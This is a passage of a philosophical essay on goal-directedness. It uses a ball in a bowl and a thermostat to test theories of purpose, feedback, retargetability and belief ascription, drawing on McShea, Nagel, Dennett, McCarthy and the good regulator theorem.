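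The physicist Inés Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, argues that we have to draw a line around the system, because whether something pursues a goal depends on where we draw it. In goal-directed behaviour, many different starting states lead to one or a few final states. A self-driving car, for example, reaches the car park from anywhere in the city. A single trip wouldn't show goal-directed behaviour, since any car can make one. When many states lead to few, the system's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, decreases. Conversely, Samengo argues, we can ascribe a goal to any system whose entropy decreases.

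The basic laws of physics are reversible, however, so a complete description of the final state would always let us work out the initial one. For Samengo, a goal appears only when an observer leaves the information about where things started outside the system.

Her main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature from nineteenth-century physics. A gas fills two chambers with a small door between them. The demon opens the door whenever a molecule approaches from the right and closes it to molecules from the left, until all the gas is in the left chamber. With 100 molecules, there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to distribute them between the chambers at the start and only one at the end, so the gas loses 100 bits of entropy. Someone who could see only the gas might reasonably say it wants to shrink.

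But the demon has to keep a record of where each molecule came from. If we count its memory as part of the system, the 2¹⁰⁰ possible starting arrangements have become 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, and the entropy hasn't changed. The gas has a goal only if we leave the demon out of the system. Samengo thinks the same is true of living things. Plants seem to grow because we define a plant as the part that comes up every spring and leave out the dirt on the ground every autumn.

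The ball has an attractor only in a description that leaves out the heat from friction. In Samengo's terms, that heat carries away the information about where someone released the ball. Adding the hill and gravity to the description changes little, because they stay nearly the same while the ball rolls. So for Samengo, the important boundary is between the ball's motion and the heat it produces, not between the ball and the hill.

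Samengo says that ascribing goals is useful when it gives accurate predictions with little effort, so observers can't ascribe them however they like. If the demon works only on weekdays, an observer who assumes that the gas wants to shrink will be wrong two days a week and will need a better account. The world also has to contain systems whose entropy goes down, so she thinks that agents depend on both observers and the world.

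Her rule is still very broad. A cup of coffee loses entropy as it cools, and it reaches room temperature from many starting temperatures, so by her account we can say that reaching room temperature is its goal. The rule also works better for things we watch than for ourselves. The walker knows that she wants to catch the bus without having to think of herself from the outside. Samengo recognizes this difficulty. She suspects that brains construct a self in much the same way as they ascribe goals to other things, but admits that she has no finished account of it.

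### McShea's field theory

Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, looks outside the moving object for whatever directs it. Like Flint, he is interested in things that return to their course after a disturbance (persistence) and can find it from many starting points (plasticity). He takes both terms from earlier writers, including the philosopher Ernest Nagel. In what he calls field theory, McShea claims that in virtually every known case, a larger physical structure, or field, surrounds the object and makes this possible. A torpedo that homes in on a ship's sound can correct its course because the sound surrounds it. When one billiard ball hits another, there is no field in this sense, since the first ball affects only the second.

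His standard example is a bacterium in a food gradient, a region where the concentration of food increases in one direction. According to Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, the bacterium swims in a straight line for a while, then tumbles at random and sets off in a new direction. Its straight runs are longer when the concentration is higher, which moves it towards the food on average. Suppose, to simplify, that half of its runs take it 3 units closer and half take it 1 unit further away. After ten runs it will be 5 × 3 − 5 × 1 = 10 units closer without ever having chosen a direction.

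If the food is spread evenly, the same bacterium keeps running and tumbling but doesn't drift in any particular direction, because there is no gradient. But the gradient isn't enough by itself, because a species that can't sense the chemical swims around in it at random. Moving toward the food therefore takes both a gradient and a bacterium that can sense it, just as rolling downhill takes both a hill and a ball.

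In *An externalist teleology* (2021), Babcock and McShea nevertheless say that the parts inside the organism provide mechanism and the field provides guidance, because only the field contains information about where the goal is. Their 2023 paper, *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, supports this with an experiment on dung beetles, which walk away from the dung pile in a straight line so that other beetles won't steal their dung. On clear nights, beetles that could see the Milky Way kept straight. When researchers put shields on their heads to block the view, the beetles became disoriented, although their legs and nerves worked as well as before.

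Gravity only pulls a ball in a bowl straight down, so the bowl must help guide it too. Field theory allows for this because Babcock and McShea also count solid things as fields, such as the sloping banks that return rainwater to a lake. On their account, the bowl and gravity direct the ball to the bottom, and the ball contributes only the weight and round shape that make this possible.

### Does field theory include too much?

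Nagel did not want to call a ball in a bowl goal-directed, so he required that a goal-directed system stay on course through some independent mechanism, like the governor that controls an engine's speed, and not just by obeying simple laws of nature. McShea drops this requirement because a governor also obeys the laws of nature, and he sees no principled way to separate the two cases. He accepts that the ball is slightly goal-directed.

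*Living systems are targeted*, a reply to field theory, makes the main objection, which is that the theory describes too many physical processes as teleological, meaning directed towards an end. According to the paper, field theory ignores the difference between processes that run down, whose end is an increase in entropy, and processes like those in living things, which use the same physical tendencies to avoid running down. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl and stops is running down, whereas a bacterium that finds food can keep going.

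McShea gives three answers. First, goal-directedness may involve less than we like to think, even in people. Second, it comes in degrees, so we can rank the ball very low and still call it goal-directed. Third, agency requires more than goal-directedness, since an organism must also contain fields that direct its parts. Babcock and McShea add that "field" is no broader a concept than "mechanism", which scientists use without complaint.

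The third answer separates the ball from the bacterium most clearly. Babcock and McShea say that a rock falling down a well controls no part of itself and is hardly an agent, while a bacterium controls the flagellum it swims with. They compare two swimmers moving away from a beach, one because she is caught in a current and the other because she wants quiet and some children nearby are noisy. Both are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer's departure is her own act.

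Babcock and McShea accept two odd results of their account. The first is that a bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside one, because nothing external is directing it. It will eventually starve there, but they say that too much agency can be bad for an organism. The second is that hurricanes have some agency, because the rotating storm directs the eye within it. This is unlikely to reassure critics who already found the theory too broad.

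### Human wants as fields

Human wants are a difficult case for the view that direction always comes from a larger field, since they seem to be inside us. McShea replies that wants are fields too. In his example in *Teleology*, he sets out to post a letter and still gets to the post office after stopping to pick up the newspaper, taking a phone call and making a detour round some roadworks. His want keeps bringing his wandering thoughts back, much as a field brings a stray object back on course. He suggests that the want is physically larger than the brain processes that produce thought and action, and surrounds them.

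So a want is outside the thoughts it directs, but still inside the person. Babcock and McShea draw on the philosopher David Hume, who held that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A person who knows where to buy bread and how to get there will still stay at home if she doesn't want any. They say that larger fields direct our wants in turn, since a newspaper advertisement or the smell of a bakery can make someone want bread.

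McShea admits that the idea of wants as large structures in the brain is speculation. Babcock and McShea point to research suggesting that emotional processes are spread over much of the brain, but they say that little is known about how wants lead to actions. Even if the idea is right, it does not mean that the ball has a preference, because the ball has no thoughts for a want to surround and the field that directs it is entirely outside it.

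Babcock and McShea also imagine an organism that swims towards light when young and away from it later in life, because a gene has switched. In their account, the gene's effect on these movements does not count as "guidance", because two goal-directed systems are involved. The light directs the swimming, and some larger field inside the organism probably directs the switch.

This may be the right way to divide up the causes, but it separates two things we need to track, the information in the light and the organism's response to it. The light carries the same information about its location whether the organism is young or old. Whether the organism approaches or flees depends on the gene, just as the ball's direction depended on the sign of *g*. If we had to say which was more like a preference, we would choose the switch between approaching and fleeing, because it is inside the organism,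 whatever set it, and we could reverse it without touching the lamp or the parts that do the swimming.

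## A thermostat: a target that can be changed separately

The dial on a thermostat is a switch of this kind. Turning it changes the temperature at which a room settles, without changing the heater or the walls. A thermostat is also simple enough for us to follow everything it does.

### The feedback loop

Many older thermostats contain a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts, so the strip bends as the room warms, and the amount of bend measures the temperature. The dial changes the set point by moving an electrical contact nearer to the strip or further away. The strip's position relative to the contact depends on how the measured temperature compares with the set point. When the room is too cold, the strip touches the contact and the heater comes on. As the air warms, the strip bends away and the heater goes off. The heater therefore affects the next measurement, which is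 why engineers call the arrangement a loop.

Suppose it is 5°C outside, and each hour the room loses a tenth of the difference between its own temperature *T* and the temperature outside. The heater adds 3 degrees an hour when it is on. Then

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − 5) + 3*u*,

where *u* is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. With the dial at 20, the heater comes on at 19.5 and goes off at 20.5. Near 20 degrees the room loses 1.5 degrees an hour with the heater off and gains 1.5 with it on, so it takes about 40 minutes to cross that range in either direction.

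Without the thermostat, the room would not stay at 20 degrees. It would cool to 5 if the heater stayed off and warm to 35 if it stayed on. In *Goal-directedness*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn use this kind of difference to separate goals from stable equilibria. They write that a stable system returns to its equilibrium without doing any work, while a goal-directed system has to intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. But whether a state would "otherwise" be an equilibrium depends on what we imagine removing. If we remove the bowl from under a ball, the place where the ball rested is no longer an equilibrium either.

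A ball in a bowl and a thermostat can follow the same equation. A heavily damped ball in a bowl of height (*x* − 3)²/2 moves at the rate d*x*/d*t* = 3 − *x*. A more elaborate thermostat, which heats or cools in proportion to the gap between the temperature *T* and the set point *S* and makes up for lost heat, gives d*T*/d*t* = *S* − *T* in suitable units. If *S* is 3, the two graphs are identical. But in the thermostat, *S* is the position of a contact inside the device, and another part measures *T*. Nothing in the bowl measures the ball's position or compares it with 3, because the force that brings the ball back comes only from the slope underneath it.

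On the hill with two valleys, the slope is a poor guide to how far the ball has to go. At −0.50, the ball is 0.45 from the bottom of the shallower valley and the slope is 0.275. At −0.20, the ball is 0.75 from the bottom but the slope is only 0.092, so the ball moves more slowly there even though it has further to go.

### Purpose as feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) made the idea that feedback might explain purpose well known. The paper is an early work of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, but it never mentions thermostats, which later became the standard example. It calls an object's behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. Active behaviour is purposeful if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in time or space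 with another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target is purposeful, but a clock, though made for a purpose, is not, because its movement has no specific final condition.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that this is vague, and use negative feedback to make it more precise. An object has negative feedback when how far it is from the goal controls what it does. They call purposeful behaviour with negative feedback teleological. A snake's strike at a frog may be purposeful but not teleological, because it is too quick for the snake to correct on the way. They also distinguish predictive from non-predictive behaviour. A cat runs towards where a mouse is going to be, whereas an amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to. Like the amoeba, our thermostat doesn't predict, since it responds only to the present temperature.

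Feedback doesn't guarantee success. A machine following a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing further each time until it misses altogether. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Such failures are a problem for theories that define goals by the results a system usually achieves. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, asks how these theories can distinguish a system that never reaches its goal from one that has no goal. With a thermostat, we can at least read the goal off the dial. On a −15°C night the heater may be unable to get the room above 15°C, but the set point is still 20°C, and the room will reach it when the weather warms up.

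Under the 1943 classification, whether a rolling ball or a thermostat is active depends on what we count as part of the object. The ball alone seems to be excluded at the first step, because its energy comes from whoever carried it up the hill. If we count the ball, the hill and the Earth as one object, the energy is stored inside it and the behaviour is active. Similarly, the thermostat's strip and switch supply none of the heat, so the thermostat is active only if we include the heater and its fuel. Without them it resembles a soaring bird, which the classification treats as passive because the bird controls energy that remains outside it. But a bird can surely soar towards its nest on purpose, so the source of the energy looks like the wrong test for purpose.

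### Taylor's objection and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, thought the definitions were far too broad. "Behaviour" covered any change in an object's relation to its surroundings, so a still object would be behaving if the things around it moved. "Correlation" was left undefined, and in ordinary use it covers almost any mutual relationship between two things, so a ball that comes to rest against a stone would have reached a correlation with the stone.

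It isn't clear that feedback solves this problem. Taylor restated negative feedback as what happens when the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. Tugby credits him with the example of a pendulum that is pushed aside by a gust of wind and returns to its lowest point in smaller and smaller swings. The further the pendulum swings out, the harder gravity pulls it back, so it fits Taylor's wording rather well. Taylor also suspected that nobody could identify the goal of a lifeless object without tacitly bringing in human purposes.

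Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor's objections in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*. In a passage quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, they imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to our analysis whether a person or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls is driving the car. Tugby reports that they also point out that a weapon could be organized to kill innocent people even though its designer didn't intend it to. If so, we can't infer a machine's purpose from its designer's intentions.

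These are good replies to someone who thinks that no machine could have a purpose of its own, but they don't exclude the pendulum. Rosenblueth and Wiener may not have wanted to exclude it. Tugby notes that they seem willing to count a magnetic compass and a weighted roulette wheel as goal-directed, and suspects that they would accept a ball in a bowl as a weak case. Rosenblueth and Wiener also faulted Taylor for not offering his own account. He replied that the omission might make his paper less interesting but did not obviously weaken his criticisms, which seems right.

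### Nagel's independence condition

Nagel's requirement of an independent mechanism, like an engine's governor, is a condition on the variables that govern the system. As Bedau quotes it in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, these variables must be independent, so that within limits any value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. The ball fails this condition because its position in the bowl fixes the force pushing it back. A governor's arms spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam, but no law of nature ties the arms to the engine's speed unless someone connects them. With the governor disconnected, the engine can run at any speed with the arms in any position.

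Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, calls the requirement "somewhat obscure". The main uncertainty is which variables have to be independent, and Bedau tries several answers. If any two will do, a pendulum hung from a rubber band whose length changes with temperature qualifies, because gravity and temperature are independent, but it has no more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. If two independent forces must bring the system back, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath still qualifies. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated excludes the magnet, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles that keep mammals' blood at about 90% water, since each responds to the blood and not to the other.

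Nagel could instead say that whatever disturbs the system must be independent of whatever restores it. But a working thermostat fails this test too, as the philosopher Andrew Woodfield helped to show. The wiring and the laws of physics together ensure that the heater is on below 19.5 degrees and off above 20.5. Outside that narrow range, the room's temperature determines what the heater does as surely as the ball's position determines the force on it.

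In reply, Nagel revised the condition so that connections the system itself brings about no longer count. The thermostat then meets the condition, because we can cut the wire between the switch and the heater, and the heater can then be on or off at any temperature. Bedau answers that we can also shatter the bowl, after which the ball no longer comes back when we push it. Its return therefore also depended on how the parts were arranged, and not on the laws of nature alone.

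Bedau is right about that, but after we cut the wire, the strip still bends and the heater still heats, so we can vary either one and check that the other doesn't follow. Shattering the bowl removes the force that brought the ball back, which leaves nothing to vary. Nagel's condition therefore excludes the ball if we add that both variables must survive the disconnection. But the amended condition mostly shows that the thermostat has a separate controller, and doesn't explain why the room ends up at 20 degrees and not at 25.

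Bedau gives up on conditions of this kind and argues that the marble in a bowl lacks a goal because its behaviour need not be good for anyone or anything. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The marble's return to the bottom now benefits the animal and is part of a goal-directed system. That may be a sensible way to use the word "goal", but if a preference is a ranking that guides what a system does, it has to affect the system's behaviour, and the benefit to the animal does not change how the marble rolls. A thermostat left on in an empty house also keeps heating the rooms to 20 degrees, whether or not this is good for anyone.

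### Turning the dial, and other ways to interfere

If we turn the dial from 20 to 22 degrees, the contact shifts slightly and the room's temperature starts to cycle between 21.5 and 22.5 degrees. The strip, wire, heater and room are otherwise unchanged. A system is *retargetable* when a small change like this gives it a new end state and leaves the rest of the mechanism alone. To make the ball settle somewhere new on its hill, we would have to reshape the ground.

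Turning a thermostat's dial changes what the heater will do without directly warming the room, and it can be done hours before the heater next comes on. One could argue that a ball in a light dish is retargetable too, because we can slide the dish along a table and the ball will settle in a new place. But in that case our hand moves the ball, by pushing on it through the side of the dish. This difference may be one of degree, since we can imagine dishes on motors and very stiff dials, but it is large in ordinary cases.

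One reader of Flint's essay on optimization observed that we could also retarget the thermostat by tampering with its sensor. If the sensor reads 2 degrees too low, the thermostat will hold the *reading* at about 20, so the room will settle at about 22, as if we had turned up the dial. We could say that the device now prefers 22 degrees, or that it still prefers 20 and has the temperature wrong. The second description treats the reading as something like a belief, which a thermostat may not have.

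Changing the heater's power does not change the target. With a stronger heater that adds 4 degrees an hour, the room warms from 19.5 to 20.5 in 24 minutes instead of 40, but it stays in the same range. A heater that adds only 1 degree an hour never gets the room above 15. Turning the dial from 20 to 25 would then make no difference, because the heater is already on all the time. The room ends up colder because the system is less capable, as the walker was with a broken ankle.

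One exception is reversing the switch so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm. The room then moves away from 20 degrees and ends near 5 or 35, depending on where it started. This is like the reversed sign in the code of Flint's robot. But it doesn't let us choose a new temperature as the dial does, because 5 and 35 are the temperatures the room reaches with the heater always off or always on.

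Unlike the ball, the thermostat has a part that sets a target, and we can change that part separately from the parts that bring the room to that target. This also gives us a reason to locate the target inside the device. Householders usually choose the setting, but if a child knocks the dial to 28, the thermostat will heat the room to 28 even though nobody wants that.

### Is the room regulating the thermostat?

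This assumes that the thermostat regulates the room. A participant in an online discussion pointed out that we can also describe the environment as optimizing the thermostat. If the strip bends too far one way, the heater stays off and the room cools until the strip bends back. If it bends too far the other way, the heater comes on and the room warms. The room therefore keeps the strip within a narrow range of positions, just as the thermostat keeps the room within a narrow range of temperatures. Taylor had noticed this circularity in 1950, writing that a thermostat "controls, and is in turn controlled by, temperature".

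One way to tell the two descriptions apart is to see where the target can be changed. To keep the strip at a different bend, we would turn the dial, which is on the thermostat. Opening a window or insulating the walls changes how long the heater stays on and off, but the strip stays within the same range as long as the heater can compensate. If the room were the regulator, its target would be stored in the thing it was regulating. That's possible, but it makes it more natural to say that the thermostat regulates the room, and this reason doesn't depend on our liking warm rooms.

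Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, answered the participant differently. He said he meant optimization as a concrete type of computation, not as a pattern of behaviour. This computation stores models of the world and goals, and actively searches for actions that further those goals. As far as he could see, neither the thermostat nor the world outside it does this. If he is right, neither is an optimizer in his sense, so we don't need to decide which is optimizing the other.

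This deals with the reversal but leaves open what counts as a model and a search. The participant imagined a simple bacterium that senses temperature, light and salt, and responds to each with a particular movement. One could describe it as searching a three-dimensional map. Demski's test would be easier to apply to the inside of the bacterium than to its path through the water. If each sensor only triggers a fixed movement, and nothing inside compares possible movements beforehand, the bacterium isn't doing the kind of search he describes.

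David Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame of reference. They start from four properties that earlier writers had considered essential to an agent: it has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it adapts. They argue that each of these depends on choices that somebody has to make first. For example, any behaviour maximizes some function, so we need a rule for deciding which functions count as goals before we can ask whether a thermostat has one.

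Some answers are still better than others. A passenger's speed also depends on whether we measure it relative to the ground or the train, but once we choose, there is a fact about how fast she is moving. Similarly, if we draw the boundary around the thermostat and its heater, there is a fact about what happens when someone turns the dial. If we draw it around the whole household, it also includes the person who turns the dial down every night. The set point is then one of the things that person adjusts to keep the house comfortable, rather than the system's target.

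## Whether a thermostat models the room

Demski's answer assumed that a thermostat has no model of the world. Many people would agree, and some would add that this is why it has no real preference for 20 degrees. But the thermostat's metal strip bends with the room's temperature, and some writers call that a belief. Before we can say whether a preference requires a model of the world, we need to know what counts as having one, and the ball passes some of the proposed tests.

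### Three beliefs about the temperature

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. He ascribed nothing else to it, including beliefs about whether the heat is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or what it believes. In his account, the thermostat doesn't need to understand the concept of being too cold, because the sentence "The room is too cold" is part of our language and not the thermostat's.

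McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought it useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. He admitted that nobody needs to talk about beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly being provocative. But such talk applies to thermostats that work in different ways, since one with a metal strip and one with an electronic sensor both have a state that we can describe as believing the room is too cold.

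Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can also help to find a fault. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house got too hot, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether another thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. In fact, a controller was trying to turn off the hot water but couldn't because a valve had stuck. Since the problem was a failed attempt rather than a false belief, the repair required a plumber instead of a new sensor.

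McCarthy did not want to ascribe beliefs to everything. On his account, a good set of beliefs is reasonably consistent, changes sensibly with what the system observes, and makes the system's actions look like ways of achieving its goals. If two sets explain its behaviour equally well, we should choose the smaller one. We would ascribe no beliefs to a motionless stone, because we can explain what it does without them.

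The ball is a harder case than the stone because it moves. We could ascribe to a ball in a bowl the goal of being at the bottom and three possible beliefs: that it is to the left of the bottom, to the right of it, or already there. These would correctly predict which way it rolls. But each belief would only restate the ball's position, so McCarthy's preference for the smaller set of beliefs counts against ascribing them.

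John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought such talk was only a metaphor, even for thermostats. We say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, he wrote, because our tools are extensions of our own purposes. For his main argument, which was about computers, he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for answering strings of Chinese symbols with other strings. His answers might be as good as a native speaker's, but he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, and that an adding machine understands "exactly nothing". In a later book, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he called McCarthy's claim about thermostats his all-time favourite exaggeration about computers.

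McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he was not ascribing beliefs to all machinery, and that light switches and telephones had none. He compared the thermostat's beliefs to the numbers 0 and 1. We wouldn't need a number system if we never had to count more than one thing, but a number system without 0 and 1 would be strange. He also suggested telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot and turning off the furnace.

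Searle could say that "fool" is a metaphor too, so the candle example doesn't answer him, but it does show a difference between the thermostat and the ball. The candle bends the strip without heating the rest of the room, so the thermostat's state no longer matches the temperature it normally tracks. We can push the ball or tilt the ground to move the lowest point, but we can't leave the ball and the ground as they are and make the ball roll as if it were on the other side of the bowl. The ball's position directly determines the force on it, so it has no separate state that could be wrong about its position.

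One could object that the candle doesn't make the thermostat's reading wrong either, because the air right next to the strip really is hot. To call the reading a mistake, we first have to decide that it is about the room and not about the air next to the strip.

### Treating something as rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) offers a way to decide whether a system has beliefs and what they are about. It describes three ways to predict what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we use its physical make-up and the laws of nature. In the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as designed, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and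 predict that it will act on them. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way really does have beliefs and desires.

Dennett saw that this might include too much. We could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. Dennett answered that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and chose the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance did not help us predict its behaviour. But it is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and chess computers will do.

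On the hill with two valleys, the intentional stance works less well for the ball than for the lectern. A ball that knew the hill and wanted the lowest ground would not settle in the shallower valley, as the real ball can. We could get the correct prediction by saying that the ball knows only the slope directly beneath it. But we would have to look at the slope to work out what the ball "knows", and we could predict its path from the slope alone, so the belief adds no more to the prediction than the lectern's did.

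Dennett might not have ruled out the ball altogether. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths, and this explanation helped him protect his water pump. Dennett included lightning in a mixed list of cases, some of which he thought might be mere metaphor, but he said the strategy works at least a little even in the worst of them.

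Critics often complain that the usefulness of the intentional stance seems to depend on who is using it. An engineer doesn't need it for a thermostat, and the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that Martians with a perfect grasp of physics might not need it for us. Would we then have no beliefs from their point of view? Dennett replied that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers on the telephone as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. But unless they also saw that countless other movements, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, they wouldn't understand what happened.

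A ball can reach the bottom of a bowl by many different paths, and the bowl's shape is enough to explain why they all end in the same place. But to explain why a telephone call and a letter can both lead to a stockbroker's order for the same shares, we have to mention what the broker believes and wants.

Dennett credited the thermostat with less specific beliefs than McCarthy did. We could disconnect the control mechanism from the heater and use it to regulate the level of water in a tank or the speed of a train, and nothing inside it would show that it had ever controlled heat. From its internals alone, we can say only that it "believes" some A is too F or too G, and does K in response. One of its states is about a particular boiler only because the mechanism is connected to that boiler. The same explanation applies to the candle. The strip's state is about the room because the room normally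 bends the strip and the heater then warms the room, but that connection is thin and easy to replace.

Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat more connections to the world. It gets an eye that can recognize people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if told that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its own fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes it harder to use the device for anything except heating a building. If we attached it to a train, it would detect the difference, and its internal state would change in response.

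According to Dennett, there is "no magic moment" on the way from the simple thermostat to a system that really represents the world. The simple thermostat has a minimal representation, a household robot would have a more demanding one, and ours is far more demanding still. Minsky looked inside Builder for a description of a tower before he would say that it had a goal. Dennett reverses this usual order of explanation by first asking whether the intentional stance works, and only then trying to interpret some internal states as representations. They are representations because of their role in regulating what the system does.

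The hollow ball in a toilet cistern floats on the water, and as it rises, its arm closes the inlet valve. The ball's height represents the water level in Dennett's minimal sense. Lifting the ball with a finger makes it misrepresent that level, which stops the water while the cistern is still half empty. The same ball could roll down a hillside, but nothing there would use its position to control anything else.

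### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved a famous theorem in cybernetics that seems to show that anything that controls its surroundings well must have a model of them. Their paper was titled *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. If the theorem means what that title suggests, a working thermostat must model the room.

In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system's state *S* and a regulator's response *R* together determine an outcome *Z*. A regulator is good if it keeps the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible, which makes them more predictable. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too hot the other half. If the heater comes on whenever the room is too cold and goes off whenever it is too hot, the room always ends up comfortable, and the entropy is 0 bits. If the heater still goes off whenever the room is too hot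 but comes on only half the times it is too cold, the room ends up comfortable 75% of the time and cold 25%, and the entropy is about 0.81 bits.

Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so that *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*. To see why, suppose a regulator responds to one state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could reduce the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response that leads to whichever outcome is already more common overall, so it isn't one of the best. A best regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. If there are several such responses, the regulator can be simplified by keeping only one, and it will perform just as well.

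In the theorem, "model" means only this function *h*. For the thermostat, *h* maps cold to heater on and hot to heater off. It contains no information about how fast the room warms up or what will happen if the heater stays off. The theorem also allows the regulator's response to depend on the true state of the room, so the regulator doesn't have to infer that state from incomplete evidence.

The function can even be constant. If someone disconnects the heater from our thermostat on a day when it is 5°C outside, the room will end up at 5°C whatever temperature it started at, so the entropy of the outcome is zero, the lowest possible value. The disconnected heater responds to every state of the room in the same way, by doing nothing. It is therefore a good regulator and a model of the room by the theorem's definitions.

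By the standard of the good regulator theorem, the bowl under a ball also counts as a model. It pushes the ball in a direction that depends only on where the ball is, and the ball always ends up at the bottom. Anyone who uses this theorem to argue that preferences require models will have to accept that bowls have models. A more recent theorem shows that, under its assumptions, agents that can reach many different goals must have a richer kind of model, but it doesn't cover a thermostat, which has only one set point at a time.

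### Reading beliefs into a machine

A list of responses doesn't have to represent anything as likely or unlikely. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor asked when we can interpret the states of a physical system as degrees of belief. A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and uses Bayes' rule to revise that probability when new evidence arrives.

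An interpretation in their sense has two parts. One is a model of how hidden facts about the world produce the inputs that the system receives. The other assigns each internal state *y* a probability distribution ψ*ᵧ*(*h*) over those hidden facts *h*. The interpretation is consistent if the system's states change as the beliefs should. Suppose that an input *s* moves the system from state *y* to state *z*. If the hidden fact doesn't itself change, we need

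ψ*_z*(*h*) = *P*(*s* | *h*) ψ*ᵧ*(*h*) / Σ *P*(*s* | *h*′) ψ*ᵧ*(*h*′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses *h*′. This has to hold for every state and every input, except for inputs that the system's current belief treats as impossible. The model does not have to be true, since people also reason from false assumptions.

In an example of our own, a window is either open or closed, and a sensor reports "cold" or "warm" once an hour. It reports "cold" 80% of the time if the window is open and 20% of the time if it is closed. A counter goes up by one for each "cold" and down by one for each "warm". If we start from even odds, each "cold" multiplies the odds that the window is open by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each "warm" divides them by 4. We can therefore read a count of *n* as odds of 4ⁿ to 1. A count of 1 means a probability of 4/5 (80%), and a count of 2 means 16/17 (about 94%). The counter's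 next step matches Bayes' rule whatever it has recorded so far.

If we replace the counter with a switch that stores only the latest report, a second "cold" in a row leaves the switch where the first one put it. But a second "cold" should raise the probability that the window is open, and a second "warm" should lower it, unless that probability is already 0 or 1. So the only consistent way to interpret the switch as having beliefs about the window is to say that it was certain from the start and that no evidence can change this. If we instead model the window as opening and closing at random every hour, and the sensor as never wrong, the switch counts as reasoning correctly about whether the window was open at the last report.

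Every system has a trivial interpretation in which the model contains only one hypothesis. That hypothesis has probability 1 before and after any input, so Bayes' rule never requires a change. The ball satisfies this at every position, however hard we push it, and so does a rock. We therefore learn little from the fact that a system has some consistent interpretation, and more from the fact that the counter has one with two hypotheses whose probabilities change.

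McGregor, Virgo and a co-author added desires in *Formalising the Intentional Stance* (2024). They treat a system as a process with inputs and outputs, and ask whether its outputs are the best ones given some combination of beliefs and desires. Every system again passes, because anything it does is optimal if it is described as indifferent to every outcome. Their stricter test is whether such a description fits that system's behaviour and no other. They proved that the systems that pass this test are exactly the deterministic ones, whose inputs so far determine what they do next. Choosing at random between two outputs is optimal only if both are equally good. Always choosing the first would then be optimal too, so the same description fits more than one way of behaving.

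Oddly for our purposes, the ball on a still hill passes this stricter test because its motion is deterministic, while a woman who sometimes picks at random between tea and coffee fails it. The formal work defines an interpretation precisely, but it also confirms that Dennett's lectern is not an isolated case. To rule out the ball, we need a further requirement, such as Dennett's that the interpretation help us to predict.

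### Free energy and looking ahead

The free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, takes advantage of how easily we can read beliefs into things. It applies to any system with a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which all influence between inside and outside has to pass. What is inside then tends to vary with what is outside, so we can treat the internal states as encoding a probability distribution over external ones. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, write the free energy as

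*F* = −log *P*(*o* | *m*) + KL[*Q*(*s*) ‖ *P*(*s* | *o*, *m*)].

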